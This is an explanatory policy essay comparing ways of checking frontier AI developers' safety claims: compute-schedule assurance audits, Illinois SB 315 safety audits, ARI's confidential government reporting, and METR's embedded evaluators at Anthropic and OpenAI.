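The last drawback is that developers will focus on whatever the government measures, as New York's heart surgeons did. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers report what share of their AI systems' unsupervised work a human examines. A reviewer with 1,000 changes to approve in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, yet the developer could still report that humans examined 100% of the work. The plan would therefore also require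 developers to report whether the volume and speed of the work allow a real assessment. Keeping the numbers confidential protects developers from rivals and attackers but doesn't make the numbers harder to game.

### Who checks, who pays and what the public reads

The main alternatives to a bare public filing differ in how independent the checker is and how much of the result comes out.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the public reads |
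|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance on a published schedule | The developer's board | The developer | The whole schedule and a short opinion |
| Illinois safety audit | The developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| Confidential reports, as ARI proposes | The government at first | The government at first | Combined figures and some summaries |
| METR's team at Anthropic | The developer | METR, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | METR's reports, with redactions |

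### Assurance on a compute or safety schedule

In assurance, an independent professional tests a reported statement and gives an opinion on whether it is right. A financial audit gives "reasonable" assurance, which takes a lot of testing. "Limited" assurance is cheaper, and the checker reports only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error.

For a schedule showing how many chip-hours a developer used for each kind of safety work, an auditor would do roughly the following:

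1. Compare total chip-hours with suppliers' invoices and the cluster's own logs, to make sure that the developer hasn't left any out.
2. Draw a sample of jobs labelled as safety work, and compare each label with the code that ran and the researchers' notes.
3. Find out who can change a label, and whether anyone changed many of them just before the year ended.
4. Check that the developer used the same definitions as the year before.

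The sampling needn't be expensive. Suppose a developer reports that 6% of its chip-hours went to safety. The auditor picks 60 of the chip-hours labeled as safety at random, looks up the job each belonged to, and agrees with every label. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong, because if 5% were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain at least one wrong label more than 19 times in 20. The true share is therefore very likely at least 5.7%.

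An audit would show whether a developer had inflated its figure for safety research under its own definition, which no outsider can check today. It wouldn't show whether the definition was sensible or the research any good. A developer could devote the whole reported amount to worthless experiments and still get a clean opinion. The auditor would also need AI researchers on the team, because an accountant can't tell from a computing job's code whether it was an interpretability experiment or a product improvement.

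### The Illinois safety audits

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires a yearly audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days to comply.

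The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developers it covers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model, much as California does. An auditor must then describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must give the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

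An auditor with that access could settle questions that outsiders can't. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework required. An auditor could have read what OpenAI's staff wrote about that sentence before the release. Expecting an audit may itself improve conduct. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they know an audit is coming.

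The main weakness is that a developer writes the framework its auditor tests. ARI distinguishes compliance (following the framework) from adequacy (having a good enough framework), and SB 315 covers compliance. If one developer promises to run a specific biological weapons test before every release and skips it once, the auditor has to report a deviation. A rival that promises only to test "where appropriate" could skip the test every time and pass. An auditor would also check a developer's promise to use 20% of its compute for safety if the framework contained one, but the law doesn't require such a promise.

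The audit also covers only one section of the law, and the duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours is in another. The auditor would therefore look at the developer's procedures for handling incidents but wouldn't have to confirm that the developer had reported them all.

Readers may not see the parts of an audit report that matter most. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why. Illinois officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, although the law allows for the possibility that they may sometimes hold the full one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found the same problem in a federal plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. Khan proposes that developers file the full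 version confidentially with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer rule on disputed redactions.

Developers worry that an honest audit creates evidence against them. Cooley (2026), a law firm, warns that a report could become a roadmap for regulators and turn up in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, the right to keep some communications with lawyers secret. The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a damaging finding could cost far more in a lawsuit over an accident. A careful company might respond by fixing its problems before the auditor arrives, or by writing a vaguer framework, which is cheaper.

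### When a company pays its own auditor

SB 315 prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can replace it the next year. About half of the financial auditors who exposed a client's fraud soon lost that client. If the same were true of a safety audit worth $5 million a year, an auditor who reported a serious problem would lose, on average, $2.5 million of the next year's fee.

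The best evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The better audits also led the factories to cut their pollution.

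An AI auditor has a bigger reputation to protect than a small audit firm in Gujarat. Nobody can remeasure a safety judgement the way an inspector can remeasure smoke, which if anything makes leniency harder to catch. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

ARI would use similar remedies if private firms ever take over some of the checking. Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator runs, and verifiers would have to rotate. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. ARI would also cap the share of revenue that a verifier can earn from one developer, but this is difficult in such a small industry. A verifier that divided its work equally among five developers would get 20% of its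 revenue from each.

Khan questions whether private auditors are needed at all. Governments use them when there are too many companies for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers, and hardly any firms are qualified to audit them. A government inspectorate could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. However, the obvious place to recruit inspectors is the developers, which can pay much more than a public agency.

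### Confidential reports to government

Regulators can also collect sensitive figures without publishing them. ARI proposes doing this on a timetable like that of securities filings. Each covered developer would file a confidential quarterly report, modelled on the 10-Q, about how far AI has taken over its research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change, as with an 8-K. The plan covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it by staying private.

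The reports would focus on figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute that AI systems use for research without supervision. Developers' own estimates of how many hours of human work the AI replaced would only supplement those figures. A developer could face penalties for a knowingly false statement, but not for a truthful one, however alarming. Developers might be more candid under that rule than in a prospectus, where an admission can frighten off investors.

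Government examiners would check the reports and inspect each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. Unlike the Illinois auditors, they would judge whether the safety framework is adequate, a decision ARI would never leave to a private firm. This is the only one of the four checks designed to establish whether a developer is doing enough.

The public would see much less. ARI would publish summaries of the figures on safety, evaluation and oversight, and combine the rest into periodic reports on the whole industry. Combined figures can hide the developer that people most need to know about. Suppose five developers use 8%, 7%, 6%, 5% and 1% of their compute for safety, an average of 5.4%. If the last one cuts its share to zero and the first raises its share to 9%, the average stays the same. Combined figures also aren't fully confidential, because there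 are so few developers that each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn something about its rivals.

Illinois will run a smaller version of this scheme. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. From 2029 the state will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents.

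Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. The IRS held charities' lobbying figures for years without comparing them with state records, and outsiders discovered the mismatch only because both sets of records were public. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an early proposal for confidential reporting, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) said an agency would need tight security, technical skill, legal power to act, and enough independence to use that power. Under their proposal, developers would share details of training only with government, but information about risks and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to developers that contributed their own. The outside experts would at least have a chance to notice a report that officials had ignored.

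An agency can also misuse what it knows. ARI writes that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If officials act on confidential reports without explaining why, neither the developers nor the public can tell a safety decision from a political one. ARI would let the government halt dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

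### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information", so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. The six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require some redactions.

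OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Between August and October 2026, METR used inside access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

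The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Nobody could have worked that out from Anthropic's accounts, which don't separate training from other research.

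METR also found that a public statement gave readers the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

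The public wording sounded much more certain than the company was, though it wasn't false and a shareholder would struggle to win a lawsuit over it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 2 November, four days after METR finished its work, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. METR's visit may have prompted Anthropic to add this, though the company had the same data and could have reached that view alone.

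An earlier review suggests that METR can at least change what Anthropic publishes. For the February 2026 risk report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages omitted from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

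Readers still have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since a faster race would hardly improve safety, but the public can't judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The Illinois law gives auditors no similar right to comment. METR's staff also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models during those eleven weeks.

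The harshest criticism concerns independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, which removes the usual conflict over fees, but friendships can also make a report more lenient.

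METR has since published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, so SE Gyges's September prediction that METR couldn't be a meaningful check looks too strong. Gyges's point about power still holds, because METR can publish findings but has no authority to fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by the government, and a bank can't make them leave.

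Resident evaluators are still the best-placed people to check the claims that filings cover worst. They could look up the original start date of the training run that Anthropic says it delayed until January, and check whether the cluster ran only smaller jobs in the meantime. They could measure the share of compute used for safety every week instead of relying on one week in July. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply the same definition of safety compute to both, although any blind spot it has would then affect both.

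### Whether disclosure supports stronger rules or replaces them

People who want tighter control of AI developers disagree about whether public disclosure helps. Some see it as the foundation for audits and binding standards, while others fear that governments will settle for disclosure alone.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require developers to publish safety reports, hire yearly auditors, and submit their most capable models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI has the methods and staff to replace them.

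Khan describes audits and disclosure as a "detection layer" and liability for harm as the "consequence layer". OpenAI's plan leaves the second almost entirely undefined. Detection without consequences can be worse than nothing if it makes people feel safe. A developer could publish its framework, pass its audit, host some evaluators, and then truthfully tell legislators that it was already the most closely watched company in the industry, though none of this would oblige it to be careful. Ben-Shahar and Schneider made much the same complaint about disclosure laws in general.

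The opposing argument is that an auditor needs a definite claim to test, and a disclosure rule forces the developer to make one. METR could show that Anthropic's wording was misleading only because Anthropic had published a figure to compare with the private data. Published results also let other people act. Tomei and colleagues argue that standardised disclosure and outside audits make each other more useful, because customers, insurers and investors can then compare developers and trust the comparison. If the regulator is weak or captured, only a public record lets anyone else find out.

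Recent state legislation favours adding audits to disclosure. California passed a disclosure law in 2025, and less than a year later Illinois adopted most of its provisions and added audits, which suggests that legislators there did not think disclosure was enough. Three states are a small sample, however, and developers are now lobbying Congress. A weak federal law could override all three states' laws.

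Disclosure and stronger checks complement each other as evidence, but they become substitutes when a law treats one as a reason to drop the other. The details of any federal bill therefore matter more than the general argument. ARI would let federal compliance satisfy a state rule only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well, and compliance would not give a developer immunity from lawsuits. Illinois put a similar condition in SB 315, which lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting regime instead only if that regime also requires equivalent independent audits. Congress could still override that condition.
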